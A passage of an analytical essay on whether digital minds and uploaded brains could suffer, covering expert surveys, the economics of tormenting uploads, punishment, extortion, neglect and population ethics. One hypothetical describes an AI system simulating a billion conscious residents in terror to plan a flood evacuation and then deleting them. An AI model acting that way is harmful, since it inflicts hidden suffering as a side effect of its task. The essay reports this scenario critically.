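Eon added the link to a virtual body, and neuroscientists objected most strongly to the claims about that link. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the brain could have controlled the body when the model seemed to lack the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two weeks after the announcement, other researchers released *The digital sphinx*, a deliberately absurd model in which a network based on a worm's connectome learned to move a fly's body. If a network based on another animal's brain can produce lifelike movement after enough training, such movement is weak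 evidence that a model has copied the fly's brain.

The Carboncopies foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, was wary too. Its *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. That would be a remarkable advance, since no complete map of a mouse brain exists.

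Andregg acknowledged that nobody knows what the fly experiences, if anything, but said the company takes the possibility seriously. Other people had already downloaded the connectome, run it in *Minecraft* and tried to make it play *Doom*. There is no good reason to think any of these programs suffered, but if one could suffer, nobody would know how many copies were running.

### Why an emulation might feel, and why it might not

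An accurate emulation of someone with a burned hand would cry out and report pain. According to functionalism, it would also be in pain, because a state is pain if it has the right causes and effects. Injury causes pain, which takes over a person's attention and makes them want it to stop. On this view, a computer state with the same causes and effects, for the same internal reasons as in a brain, would be pain too.

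The philosopher David Chalmers gave a well-known argument for this kind of view in 1996. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with silicon parts that send exactly the same signals, so you go on talking and reasoning as before. If silicon can't support feeling, either one replacement switches off your experience all at once, or your experience fades while you go on sincerely reporting vivid pain. Chalmers found both implausible and concluded that experience depends on how the parts are organised, not what they are made of.

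Critics can accept one of these strange results, or deny that silicon parts could do everything a neuron does. Real neurons also respond to hormones and other chemicals, and nobody knows how much of that detail matters. Critics can also point out that the surgeons install physical parts, whereas an upload is a program that calculates what such parts would do. John Searle, another philosopher, observed in 1980 that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator really adds, and they think pain is like addition in this respect.

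Some people think consciousness requires biology, and argue that a simulated mind would no more be conscious than simulated rain would be wet. On one version of this view, feeling arises from the way a living body keeps itself alive, which a program doesn't have to do. Others think consciousness requires a particular physical structure that needn't be alive. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On that theory, a brain emulation might be conscious on a chip physically wired like a brain but not on an ordinary computer, so a thief who ran a stolen upload on an ordinary computer wouldn't make it suffer, even if it seemed to scream in pain.

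Watching an emulation wouldn't show whether it was conscious, because an accurate one would make the same reports either way. In a 2020 survey, functionalism about consciousness was the most popular view among philosophers of mind, but only about 36% accepted or leaned towards it.

This uncertainty is unusual for a donor because it applies to nearly every digital mind at once. If consciousness requires living tissue, no upload or other program on a conventional computer can suffer. Newberry's estimate of the expected number of future lives would also shrink greatly, since most of those lives were digital. A donor who thinks there is a 20% chance that digital minds can suffer therefore faces an 80% chance that trying to protect them helps nobody, and a 20% chance that it might help a great many.

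### What a survey of experts found

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad asked 67 people early that year for probability estimates and their reasons. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and seven professional forecasters. The other four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad recruited participants through research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts, and by contacting people who had published on the subject.

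The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. It asked respondents to count only those that could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, so a computer with the feelings of an insect wouldn't qualify. These were the median answers.

| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
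| One will exist by 2030 | 20% |
| One will exist by 2040 | 40% |
| One will exist by 2050 | 50% |
| One will exist by 2100 | 65% |

The two medians at the top differ because digital minds may be possible but never exist. The barrier respondents mentioned most often was a catastrophe happening before anyone builds one. Governments might also ban digital minds, or companies might decide not to build them. A few respondents suspected that digital minds already existed, and the median probability that one would exist by the end of 2025 was 4.5%.

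Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who find digital minds likely or important. Most respondents had some connection with effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety. People in these communities might exaggerate the prospect, or they might be more concerned because they have studied it carefully, and we can't tell which from the survey. The seven forecasters gave a median of 15% for a digital mind by 2040, while the digital-minds researchers gave about 50%. Seven people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the gap is a reason for caution because the forecasters had less of a professional stake in the subject.

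A larger survey gives some reassurance. Noemi Dreksler, Caviola and others asked 582 AI researchers when AI systems would have subjective experience, and the median estimates were a 25% chance by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. But the two surveys used different questions, and no survey can show that experts know which systems are conscious. Caviola and Saad put more weight on respondents' reasons than on the numbers.

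Respondents also disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median rating for their collective welfare ten years after the first digital mind was 5, slightly above neutral, while 20% expected it to be negative. Optimists thought designers might build minds that enjoy their work, partly because contented workers could be more productive. Pessimists expected companies to treat digital minds as tools, and some thought that training them with rewards and punishments might be painful.

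Positive total welfare would not rule out an s-risk, since even a tiny unhappy minority could far outnumber the people alive today, as in Althaus and Gloor's example. The survey had no question about how likely such a minority was.

### How fast the numbers could grow

Respondents also estimated how soon the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of human populations of different sizes. Welfare capacity is how much a mind can be benefited or harmed, so a large figure could mean great happiness, great suffering or neither. The median estimates were that digital minds would match 1,000 people one year after the first digital mind appears, a million after two years, a billion after five and a trillion after ten.

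For these figures, Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system, a program that learns from data, and that it would exist by 2040. If so, digital minds are probably fairly easy to make, which favours fast growth. Some respondents expected much slower growth, and the mean estimate of the time to match a billion people was 89 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

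The number of digital minds could grow quickly because training a large system usually takes far more computing power than running one copy. A company that had just trained a conscious system could therefore run thousands or millions of copies almost immediately. One respondent also combined two annual trends, a 4.6-fold increase in the computing power used for training and a threefold increase in what better methods achieve with each unit of it. Together, these increase what a training run can do nearly 14-fold a year, or a thousandfold in under three years. But companies can increase the power used for training by spending more on each run, so the world's total supply of computing power may grow more slowly.

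Human emulations would probably cost much more to run at first. If the network the size of a human brain could be sped up just by adding processors, it would need about 900,000 to keep up with real time. At an assumed 100 watts each, they would use about 90 megawatts, 4.5 million times the 20 watts imagined for an upload in the LessWrong thread. Better hardware should reduce that figure, perhaps enormously. Until it does, nobody could afford to run many uploads, even though a thief could copy the files cheaply.

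Assumptions about population size affect expected value more than moderate doubts about consciousness do. Lowering the estimated chance that emulations are conscious from 80% to 8% cuts the expected number of suffering minds by a factor of ten, while lowering the assumed population from a trillion to a million cuts it by a factor of a million. A donor who is nearly certain that consciousness requires biology could still get a large expected value by assuming a large enough population. Baumann warned about this kind of reasoning, comparing it with Pascal's.

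### Why uploads may be a small part of the total

Caviola and Saad's respondents gave brain simulations a median 88% chance of being capable of experience in principle, compared with 70% for machine-learning systems. But they thought the first digital mind was more likely to be a machine-learning system (median 50%) than a brain simulation (15%), and gave a 20% chance that digital minds would never exist. Companies already spend heavily on machine learning, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Some respondents also pointed to earlier brain-simulation projects that had missed their goals.

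Uploads could become numerous even if they arrive later, since one successful upload could be copied millions of times. Advanced AI might also help scientists solve the remaining problems with uploading quickly. But by then uploads might have to compete with systems designed for particular jobs. An employer who wants accounts checked would have little reason to pay for an entire human brain. Demand for uploads might come mostly from people who want copies of themselves or of someone they love.

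For example, a future might contain a billion uploads, each with an 80% chance of being able to suffer, and a trillion other digital minds, each with a 10% chance. On average, 0.8 billion uploads and 100 billion others would be able to suffer, so uploads would make up less than 1% of the expected total. For uploads to make up half, the chance for each of the others would have to be below 0.1%. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a close copy of a brain's causal structure might accept a figure that low, but most of the respondents would not.

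Securely deleting brain scans would not help the other 99% of digital minds. Most of them would never have had a brain to scan, and the companies running them would want to keep the files. So even if the fear of simulated hell is justified, a programme limited to uploads might miss most of the minds at risk. Research on which systems can suffer could help both uploads and other digital minds.

There are still reasons to give uploads some separate attention, including that we have stronger grounds for expecting them to feel human-like pain. Brain emulation is also a small field, so people might be able to agree on rules for scans before any business depends on breaking them. But if human emulation is decades away and conscious machine-learning systems might exist by 2030, donors have more time to protect uploads than to prepare for those systems.

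## Whether anyone would make digital minds suffer

A trillion digital minds that could suffer would be no cause for alarm if they all lived well. Whether they did would depend on whoever controlled the computers. An owner might hurt them out of cruelty, to punish them, or to pressure someone else. An owner might also hurt them without wanting to, because the owner cared more about their work than how they felt.

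### Cruelty and its price

Robin Hanson replied to the LessWrong thread that torture isn't usually profitable, so it would be a small fraction of what uploads experience, even if some cruel people were rich enough to pay for a lot of it. He added that someone who worries about the amount of torture rather than the fraction should worry about any future that grows.

Many uploads could suffer even if the typical one did not. If cruel owners controlled one ten-thousandth of the hardware in a world of a trillion minds, they would hold 100 million victims. Hanson's argument is therefore more reassuring about the life of a typical upload than about the number of victims.

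The thread's author replied that torture needn't be profitable if it is as cheap as leaving a light on, because someone could do it out of spite. The author claimed that the 900 kilowatt-hours an American household uses in a month would run an upload for 100 years at the brain's 20 watts. The correct figure is about 5.1 years (900,000 watt-hours ÷ 20 watts = 45,000 hours). At an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of captivity would cost $26 in electricity, not the $1.35 the author's figure implies.

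Plenty of people could afford either amount, so the assumption of 20 watts matters much more than the arithmetic error. No computer has reached that efficiency, though engineers might hope for it. The table shows what happens at lower efficiencies.

| Power needed per mind | How long 900 kWh would run it | Electricity for one year of experience |
|---|---|---|
| 20 watts | 5.1 years | $26 |
| 1 kilowatt | 37.5 days | $1,300 |
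| 90 megawatts | 36 seconds | $118 million |

The last row uses the rough figure from earlier for a network the size of a human brain on today's graphics processors. At that price, hardly anyone could afford to torture an upload for fun. Running the mind faster wouldn't save money. According to Hanson's summary of *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so a year of experience would cost about the same whether it took a year or a minute.

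Hardware as efficient as the brain would let private individuals commit this kind of cruelty. If 100,000 people each used a household's electricity this way, they would hold about six million captives. That would be an appalling crime, but probably too small to be an s-risk. Sadists would need data centres to reach the scale of an s-risk, so the greater danger comes from cruel people who control a government or a large company.

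### Whether pain could be profitable

Hanson's premise that torture is unprofitable is also in dispute. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of uploads would effectively be slaves. He expected most people to feel little sympathy for them and the law to offer them little protection. Owners would choose docile brains to copy. They could also measure how well each worker could perform by making a few dozen copies, giving them life-or-death reasons to excel, and recording the results. They could then threaten every later copy with terrible pain if it did worse.

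The measurement matters because threats work badly when an owner doesn't know what workers can do. In an exchange published by Econlib (2016), Caplan described an owner who threatens to execute every slave whose output falls below the 90th percentile. The owner would have to kill 90% of the workforce. With accurate information, the owner could set each worker a quota they could meet.

Hanson replied that slaves today aren't known for being especially productive, and that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical labour. He said uploads would be more like the few hundred most productive people alive, who aren't driven by fear of pain. Caplan answered that the research on motivation mostly concerns workers who are free to quit. As a counterexample, he cited the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists worked in fear of death and built a bomb quickly. He acknowledged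 that this is only one case, and it doesn't show how much of their effort came from fear rather than from pride or interest in the work.

A commenter on Caplan's post doubted that owners would know so much. If uploads ran fast enough, three or four years would pass for them between an owner's daily checks. Test results would be a poor guide unless the work stayed much the same for years. The commenter added that a company that gave its uploaded managers more freedom might adapt faster and win customers.

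Caplan's scenario might involve less torture than it seems. If owners know exactly what their workers can do, nearly every worker can meet the quota and escape punishment, and docile workers need fewer threats. Most of the suffering would then come from fear and exhaustion, which could still be very bad for billions of minds. Caplan himself thinks uploads wouldn't be conscious, so he calls his scenario "a great outcome".

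### Punishment

Punishment doesn't have to make money if people believe the victims deserve it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a 2026 essay, reports a survey of attitudes to eternal punishment among 3,082 adults in six countries. The researchers looked for people who met three criteria:

- They agreed, at 5 or higher on a 7-point scale, that humanity should create a hell for evil people if none exists.
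- They chose "Forever", the last of 11 options, as the time the most evil people should spend in unbearable pain.
- They thought at least 1% of all people deserve unbearable pain forever.

All three criteria were met by 11–14% of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and by 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. When the researchers replaced the first criterion with a statement that the respondent personally would create such a system, the shares were 7–11% in the first group of countries and 16–23% in the second.

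These percentages come from only 1,084 of the 3,082 people. The researchers dropped anyone who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an invalid age. They also dropped people for inconsistency if the share of humanity they said deserves an extremely happy life and the share they said deserves unbearable pain forever added up to more than 110%.

Some readers still doubted the data. One noticed a table in which a quarter of the Chinese respondents seemed to think that at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal pain. The researchers explained that the table included nearly all participants, attentive or not. In the filtered sample, a quarter of the Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. The reader suspected that the Chinese answers were still less careful than the British and American ones. One of the researchers replied that people answering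 at random would rarely meet all three criteria, and that the main results held without the attention checks.

A rough calculation supports that reply. Someone who clicked at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of meeting the first criterion and a 1 in 11 chance of meeting the second, and would almost certainly meet the third. The chance of meeting all three is about 4%, well below the reported rates. But careless people don't always click at random. The essay suggests that many may have hurried through, read the question as asking whether they disapproved of evil people, and answered as strongly as they could. Such people would meet the criteria much more than 4% of the time.

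Some of the data are weak. In Pakistan, only 13% of the people surveyed passed the filters. Of those who did, 51% agreed with creating a hell, 25% also chose "Forever", and 10.5% met all three criteria. Half of the people who said they wanted to create an eternal hell did not want even the most evil people to suffer forever, so many of them can't have meant what they seemed to say. The samples also came from online survey sites and don't represent whole countries. The safest reading is that a minority in several countries will endorse eternal torment in a survey, but the size of that minority is uncertain.

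Few people who give that answer would act on it. They would need the technology, the power to use it, and neighbours who couldn't or wouldn't stop them. Religious belief might restrain them too. In Christianity and Islam, creating hell is reserved for God, and the researchers know of no serious theologian who has proposed building one with technology. The researchers worry more about fanatics who might want to make scripture literally true, or about secular rulers who consider their opponents irredeemable. Support for creating a hell correlated modestly with measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37) and sadism (0.25).

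More people might act on their survey answers if an AI system were powerful enough to carry out any instruction, because building a hell could then be as easy as answering a survey. The punishment wouldn't have to use much power either. If each upload used 20 watts, uploads of one per cent of the world's eight billion people, or 80 million, would use 1.6 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large power station. But a regime would have to scan those people first, and if each upload used 90 megawatts, the same supply could run fewer than 20.

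A court might want a sentence that is severe but not eternal. After a British court gave two people life sentences, with a minimum of 30 years, for murdering a child, the philosopher Roache considered in *Enhanced punishment* how technology could make punishment harsher. If the state uploaded a convict and ran the upload a million times faster than a brain, the upload could serve a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours. Roache thought this would be much cheaper than keeping somebody alive in prison for 1,000 years.

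She also doubted that anyone would ever solve the philosophical problems well enough to make it practical. If scanning only copies the convict, the court punishes a new mind that remembers the crime rather than the person who committed it. If scanning destroys the brain, the state may have executed the convict and then punished a copy.

Practical Ethics' *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment* and several newspapers interpreted Roache as approving of such technology. Roache replied in *The future of punishment* that she endorsed none of these methods and wanted people to assess them before any government adopted them without thinking. She saw a problem for retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their crimes. Rules against inhumane punishment prevent courts from punishing the worst crimes that severely, and Roache suspected that someone might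 one day argue for using technology to make those punishments proportionate.

A commenter on her first post pointed out that governments don't need new technology to punish people cruelly. Whips and branding irons are cheap, and Britain stopped using them because it considers them wrong. A country that refuses to whip a torturer in return for his cruelty has no reason to use a computer to make him suffer as his victims did. This makes today's liberal democracies less likely to torture uploads as punishment, but other governments may be less restrained. A strict rule that punishment must be proportionate to the crime would also forbid an eternal hell, because no crime causes infinite suffering.

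### Threats

*Research priorities for preventing threats* describes threats as one of the most plausible ways an s-risk could come about. Someone might make threats to extort money or concessions, or carry them out as a conflict escalates. Digital minds could be unusually convenient hostages. An extortionist could create as many as the hardware allowed, keep them where no rescuer could reach them, and hurt them without damaging anything the extortionist valued.

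*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* analyses extortion with a simple example. These are the results for each side, in arbitrary units.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a threat | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The target gives in | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| The target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat | 9,500 | 0 |

The threatener gains 1,000 if the target gives in and otherwise always carries out the threat, losing 500. Making threats is therefore profitable only when more than a third of targets give in. If using simulated hostages reduced the loss to 5, threats would be profitable even if only one target in 200 gave in.

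Refusing to give in weakens the motive for making threats because a threatener who expects a refusal has nothing to gain. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, giving in encourages others to extort you, unlike an ordinary bargain, which encourages them to trade with you. But a refusal doesn't save hostages the threatener already holds. It protects future victims only if threateners know in advance that the target will refuse, and when making a threat takes almost no effort or resources, nearly every target has to refuse. Researchers also study bargaining methods that might stop threats from leading to disaster.

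Some threateners would carry out a threat even at a loss, because doing so makes their next threat more believable. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of mafia members who gain respect by following through, but says that carrying out a threat would probably hurt the threatener's reputation in most cases, though this is far from clear. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that people believe fanatics' threats more readily, because fanatics have fewer moral limits.

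An extortionist also needs a target who cares about the hostages. Most heads of government today would give up nothing to spare simulated strangers, and a threat to bomb a city would be far more effective. Even a sympathetic target might not believe the hostages existed, since an extortionist could fake their cries with an ordinary recording. Simulated hostages would become more useful to extortionists if societies came to care about digital minds and had reliable ways to tell which ones were conscious. Those changes would also make it easier to pass laws against hurting digital minds, so the net effect on the danger is hard to predict.

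### Suffering through neglect

An owner who feels no malice might still cause suffering while trying to do something useful. Suppose city officials ask an AI system to plan a flood evacuation. The system simulates the city's 100,000 residents for one day and repeats the simulation 10,000 times with different plans. If the simulated residents are detailed enough to be conscious, a billion of them each live through a day of terror, about 2.7 million years of experience in total. The system then deletes them and recommends a good plan. Bostrom called this kind of mistreatment "mind crime" in *Superintelligence*. City officials might never find out about the victims, because they exist only inside the computer.

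A simulation might not need residents detailed enough to suffer. Engineers predict how crowds move by treating people as simple particles, and a simpler model that gives the same answer is cheaper to run. In such cases, saving money would also avoid creating minds that could suffer. The risk is greater when accurate predictions require closely imitating human thought, such as when testing how people would respond to a new medicine for depression.

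Digital workers could suffer for similar reasons. Their owner might set the conditions that made them most productive without ever learning whether those conditions hurt. Competition would put pressure on a company to treat its workers badly, because a rival that gave its workers no breaks could charge less. Caplan thinks the pressure would increase as the economy expands because kindness would cost more, but output would rise along with the total cost. If rest breaks used 5% of each worker's running time, they would reduce output by 5% whether the company ran a thousand workers or a trillion.

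Uncertainty about consciousness makes neglect easier to excuse. In a short dialogue in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, two people are about to fumigate when one hears what may be someone knocking from inside. The other says to start because it might only be the wind. The dialogue illustrates that doubt is a reason for care when someone might be inside, particularly if precautions take little effort. A company also has a reason not to investigate whether its digital workers suffer if finding out would lose it money.

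Some people think neglect is a larger risk than deliberate cruelty because it doesn't require anyone to want victims to suffer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expected few future beings to want misery for its own sake, but accepted that indifferent owners could cause it as a side effect. Neglect could also affect more minds, since companies would run most digital minds to do useful work. If a trillion neglected workers each suffered a little, 100 million victims of cruelty would each have to suffer 10,000 times as much for the totals to be equal. Torture might be that much worse than a dull or tiring job, depending on how one compares them.

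*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* makes the opposite prediction. As technology improves, people gain more control over the world, so what happens depends increasingly on what powerful people want. For instance, deaths from infectious disease and starvation have fallen sharply since 1800. If this continues, accidental harm will shrink and deliberate harm will make up a larger share of the harm that remains.

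That argument works best for harms that powerful people want to avoid. They had good reasons to fight diseases that could kill them and their children, but factory farming grew during the same period. Neglect of digital minds might likewise persist in a technologically advanced society if the people in charge could prevent it but did not want to pay to do so.

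## How much suffering should count against happiness

Even if nearly every owner treated digital minds well, a few minds might end up in a simulated hell. Suppose a future contains 1,000 excellent lives for each life in hell. Everyone in this debate would prefer the excellent lives without the hell, but they disagree about whether the future is worth having if it must include both. The answer depends on how much suffering counts against happiness.

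### Four views of the same future

A classical utilitarian adds up all the happiness and subtracts all the suffering, giving equal weight to equal amounts. Someone with a weighted view does the same sum but first multiplies the suffering by some number, such as ten. On a lexical view, some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. People who accept the asymmetry about creating lives think that creating a miserable life makes the world worse but creating a happy one doesn't make it better.

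In this table, an excellent life is worth 1, and the hell-life contains as much suffering as an excellent life contains happiness.

| View | 1,000 excellent lives | One hell-life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | +1,000 | −1 | +999 |
| Weighted (suffering counts 10 times as much) | +1,000 | −10 | +990 |
| Weighted (suffering counts 1,000 times as much) | +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
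| Lexical | +1,000 | Outweighs any number of excellent lives | Below zero |
| Asymmetry | 0 | −1 | −1 |

On a weighted view, the good and bad in the future balance when one hell-life counts as much as 1,000 excellent lives. The future is never worth creating on a lexical view, even if it has a trillion excellent lives for each hell-life.

The asymmetry leads to the same verdict for a different reason. If we replace the hell-life with a life only slightly worse than nothing, most people with a lexical view would accept the bargain, because the suffering is no longer extreme. Someone who believes in the asymmetry would still refuse, because creating the excellent lives adds nothing to the total. But if the 1,000 people already existed and could become much happier, their added happiness would count.

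The philosopher John Broome describes a couple who stay childless because they expect their own lives to be better without children. According to *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, many people think the couple had no moral reason to have a child for the child's sake, but would see strong reasons against having a child whose life would be very bad. Applied strictly, this asymmetry makes a future with a trillion happy lives and one miserable life worse than one with no lives at all. Philosophers disagree about whether people who accept the asymmetry must accept this conclusion. Either way, the asymmetry does not justify harming people who already exist.

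In the table, the hell-life is also assumed to be no longer than an excellent life, but a computer could keep a mind in hell for much longer. If excellent lives last 80 years and the hell-life lasts 100,000, this future contains 80,000 happy years and 100,000 years of torment. Even a classical utilitarian would then think it worse than nothing, if a year in hell is at least as bad as an excellent year is good.

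### Amounts and shares

Hanson's reply to the LessWrong thread implies that anyone who objects to the amount of torture must object to any growing civilisation, while anyone who objects only to its share may be reassured. Suppose 0.1% of people are always in hell and everyone else has an excellent life. The last two columns show the total value if one life in hell cancels out 10 or 2,000 excellent lives.

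| Population | People in hell | Excellent lives | Total at 10 to 1 | Total at 2,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 999,000 | +989,000 | −1,001,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 million | 999 million | +989 million | −1.001 billion |

If one person in a thousand lives a hellish life and the rest live excellent ones, a civilisation that grows a thousandfold will have a thousand times as many victims, but each person's chance of being one will still be one in a thousand. Growth also multiplies the civilisation's total value by a thousand, which makes a good civilisation better and a bad one worse. It is bad overall only if one hellish life outweighs 999 excellent ones.

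Hanson's choice between amounts and shares therefore leaves out people with a moderate weighted view, who can object to every one of the million victims and still think the larger civilisation is better overall. Someone with a lexical view would think growth is an improvement only if the number of victims doesn't rise, so the share in hell would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.0001%.

Caring only about the share has odd results. A million victims would be no worse than 1,000 if the share were the same, and we could improve the world by adding happy people while every victim kept suffering. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem for people who judge a population by its average happiness. If ten people are extremely unhappy, adding an eleventh who is slightly less unhappy raises the average, even though it only creates another miserable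 person.

The thread's author objected that a person in hell gets no comfort from other people's happiness. The author also wrote that, by Hanson's reasoning, we could make up for starvation by giving rich Americans intense artificial pleasure. A classical utilitarian would have to accept this if the pleasure were great enough, though feeding the hungry would almost certainly do more good for the money.

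### The child in Omelas

Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on one child's misery, illustrates this objection. If anyone rescued the child from her filthy room, the city's prosperity and beauty would end. Most citizens learn to live with this, but a few leave for good. Many readers sympathise with those who leave, and some conclude that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering like the child's.

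In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) doubts that the story supports this conclusion. Leaving the city does nothing for the child. He thinks we sympathise with those who leave because they refuse to take part in wronging her. To test this, he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country and that the city's happiness doesn't depend on her pain, though rescuing her would still destroy the city. In this version, he no longer feels that the citizens must give up everything. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that his own reaction to a similar story by William James persists after a change of this kind.

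A society that lived off tormented digital workers would resemble Omelas, and people could refuse to benefit from it without deciding how much suffering outweighs how much happiness. But nobody else's good life depends on a sadist's private simulated hell, so the authorities could free the victims and leave everyone else as happy as before. Omelas is therefore no reason to think the other lives in that future are worthless.

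### Ord's case against negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism is a family of views on which we should produce the best outcome, and suffering counts for more than happiness in judging outcomes. Toby Ord argued against every version of it in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a 2013 essay addressed to friends in effective altruism.

He first considered the view that only suffering counts. On this view, nothing would be wrong if people in a painless utopia lost nearly all their joy and kept only the mild pleasures of piped music and potatoes. The view that happiness counts but can never outweigh any pain, however small, is hardly better, because we would have to reduce the whole utopia to music and potatoes to spare one person a prick from a rose thorn.

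Most defenders of a lexical view therefore apply it only to extreme suffering. Ord replied with a chain of pains running from agony down to a pinprick, each barely milder than the one before. Suppose there are 100 steps and each pain is twice as bad as the next. The agony is then 2^100 times as bad as the pinprick, or about 10^30 times, which is still finite. If one happy year outweighs a pinprick, about 10^30 happy years outweigh the agony. To avoid this conclusion, someone with a lexical view could say that at one point in the chain, a barely noticeable increase makes the pain infinitely worse, that extra pinpricks become infinitely worse at some number, or that happiness can't keep adding value.

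Ord objected to weighted views on the grounds that happiness and suffering have no natural common unit, so it is unclear what "ten times as much" means. Benthamite, in a short video, proposed measuring both by the matter needed to produce them. One unit of happiness would be the happiness of the happiest brain that a fixed number of particles could form, and one unit of suffering would be the suffering of the most miserable. But the miserable brain might feel its pain more intensely than the happy one feels its joy, and a tenfold weight might then only reflect that difference.

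Ord thought happiness and suffering were best compared by how much each experience adds to or takes from a person's wellbeing. He then imagined that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness, which would leave each person 5 units better off. But if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, the exchange is worth 10 − 50 = −40 for each person, so we ought to prevent it even though it is good for everybody. Ord considered this the main argument against all forms of negative utilitarianism.

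The argument is strong when applied to people who choose some pain for their own happiness, such as runners. It has less force against the future with 1,000 excellent lives for each hell-life, because the person in hell gets none of the happiness. One could give suffering extra weight only when one person suffers and another benefits. But Ord suggested that such judgements often come from concern for whoever is worst off. He asks whether you would rather spare a very fortunate person a minor pain or give some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Anyone who chooses the second is giving priority to the worse off, not to relieving suffering as such.

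### Suffering-focused replies

Knutsson (2016) complained that Ord made strong claims without enough caveats and without citing published work that disputes them. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* challenges the idea that happiness can outweigh suffering at all. It argues that nothing about excitement or gratitude makes either the opposite of pain, and that a completely undisturbed mind may already be as well off as a mind can be. If so, Ord's utopians would lose nothing by giving up their joy, provided they never missed it. Most people will find that hard to believe, since falling in love seems better than feeling no discomfort.

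In a response to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that many objections to negative utilitarianism have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. For example, a classical utilitarian has to accept that torturing one person could be worthwhile if it gave enough other people a slight pleasure.

Mogensen shows that a lexical view follows from two premises that many people find plausible:

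1. There is some number of tortured lives, such as ten billion, that would be worse than any number of lives only slightly worse than nothing.
2. Enough of those slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones.

The first premise implies that one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If one tortured life were no worse than a million slightly bad ones, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than 10^16 slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise. The same contradiction arises with any other number in place of a million. The second premise implies that some number of slightly bad lives would outweigh 1,000 excellent lives. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives together, so it would also outweigh the 1,000 excellent lives, and by the same reasoning it would outweigh a trillion.

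The proof assumes that we can always compare two populations, that the comparisons are consistent, and that they don't depend on people whom the choice doesn't affect. Mogensen finds that dropping these assumptions does little to avoid the conclusion or creates serious problems of its own. Ord's chain of pains gives a reason to reject the first premise, but then enough slightly bad lives would be worse than ten billion lives of agony. Rejecting the second premise means that adding some very good lives would justify any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen's argument shows that people who reject the lexical conclusion must also give up something plausible, but he doesn't claim that we should accept it.

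A serious objection to a lexical view is that it seems to rank an empty future above almost any realistic one. Even if it took ten billion tortured lives to outweigh everything else, we would expect that many among the 10^28 future people in Newberry's pessimistic estimate if each had a one in 10^18 chance of such a life. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart made a similar objection to minimising suffering, and many philosophers think it refutes the view. Mogensen replies that a ranking of outcomes does not by itself determine what we ought to do, and that we may have powerful reasons to preserve humanity regardless, so the ranking doesn't justify killing anyone.

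### Whether a second copy doubles the harm

All these comparisons require counting victims, which is harder when the victims are copies. If a thief tortures two copies of an upload in exactly the same way, so that they go through the same states in the same order, it is unclear whether this is twice as bad as torturing one.

One reason to count the suffering of identical copies separately is that each machine produces its own pain. If the police shut one down, the other keeps running, and they still have good reason to find it. If the second copy didn't count, a thief with one captive mind could start a thousand duplicates without doing further harm. Your own pain would also matter less if, by coincidence, someone in a distant galaxy were having exactly the same experience.

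If a mind is a pattern of computation, two machines running the same pattern may produce one experience in two places, just as two copies of a novel contain one story. Some computers run every calculation three times and compare the results to catch errors. If each run counted separately, moving an unhappy mind to such a computer would triple its suffering, even though nothing in its life would change.

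Even a small chance that identical copies count separately can give a large number of them substantial expected weight. A donor who gives that view a 50% chance would treat a million tortured copies as about 500,000 victims. At 1%, the donor would still treat them as about 10,000. The same reasoning applies to happy lives, so a million identical copies of one excellent life might be worth much less than a million different ones.

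### What people say in surveys

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants recruited online in the United States. In one, people imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants, some with experiences like falling in love and the rest with experiences like torture. On average, participants wanted about 76% of the inhabitants to be happy before they thought it better for the world to exist, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

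The participants might have thought torture was more intense than love, so in another experiment the researchers described mild happiness and suffering of equal intensity. The average fell to about 62%, or 1.6 to one, and the most common answer was 51%, which is the classical utilitarian answer. The future with 1,000 excellent lives for each hell-life would easily meet either average.

People seem stricter about causing an outcome than about judging it. In a pilot study, the same team asked 172 people what ratio of happy to unhappy lives they would require before pushing a button to create a new world. The average answer was about 100 to one, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*.

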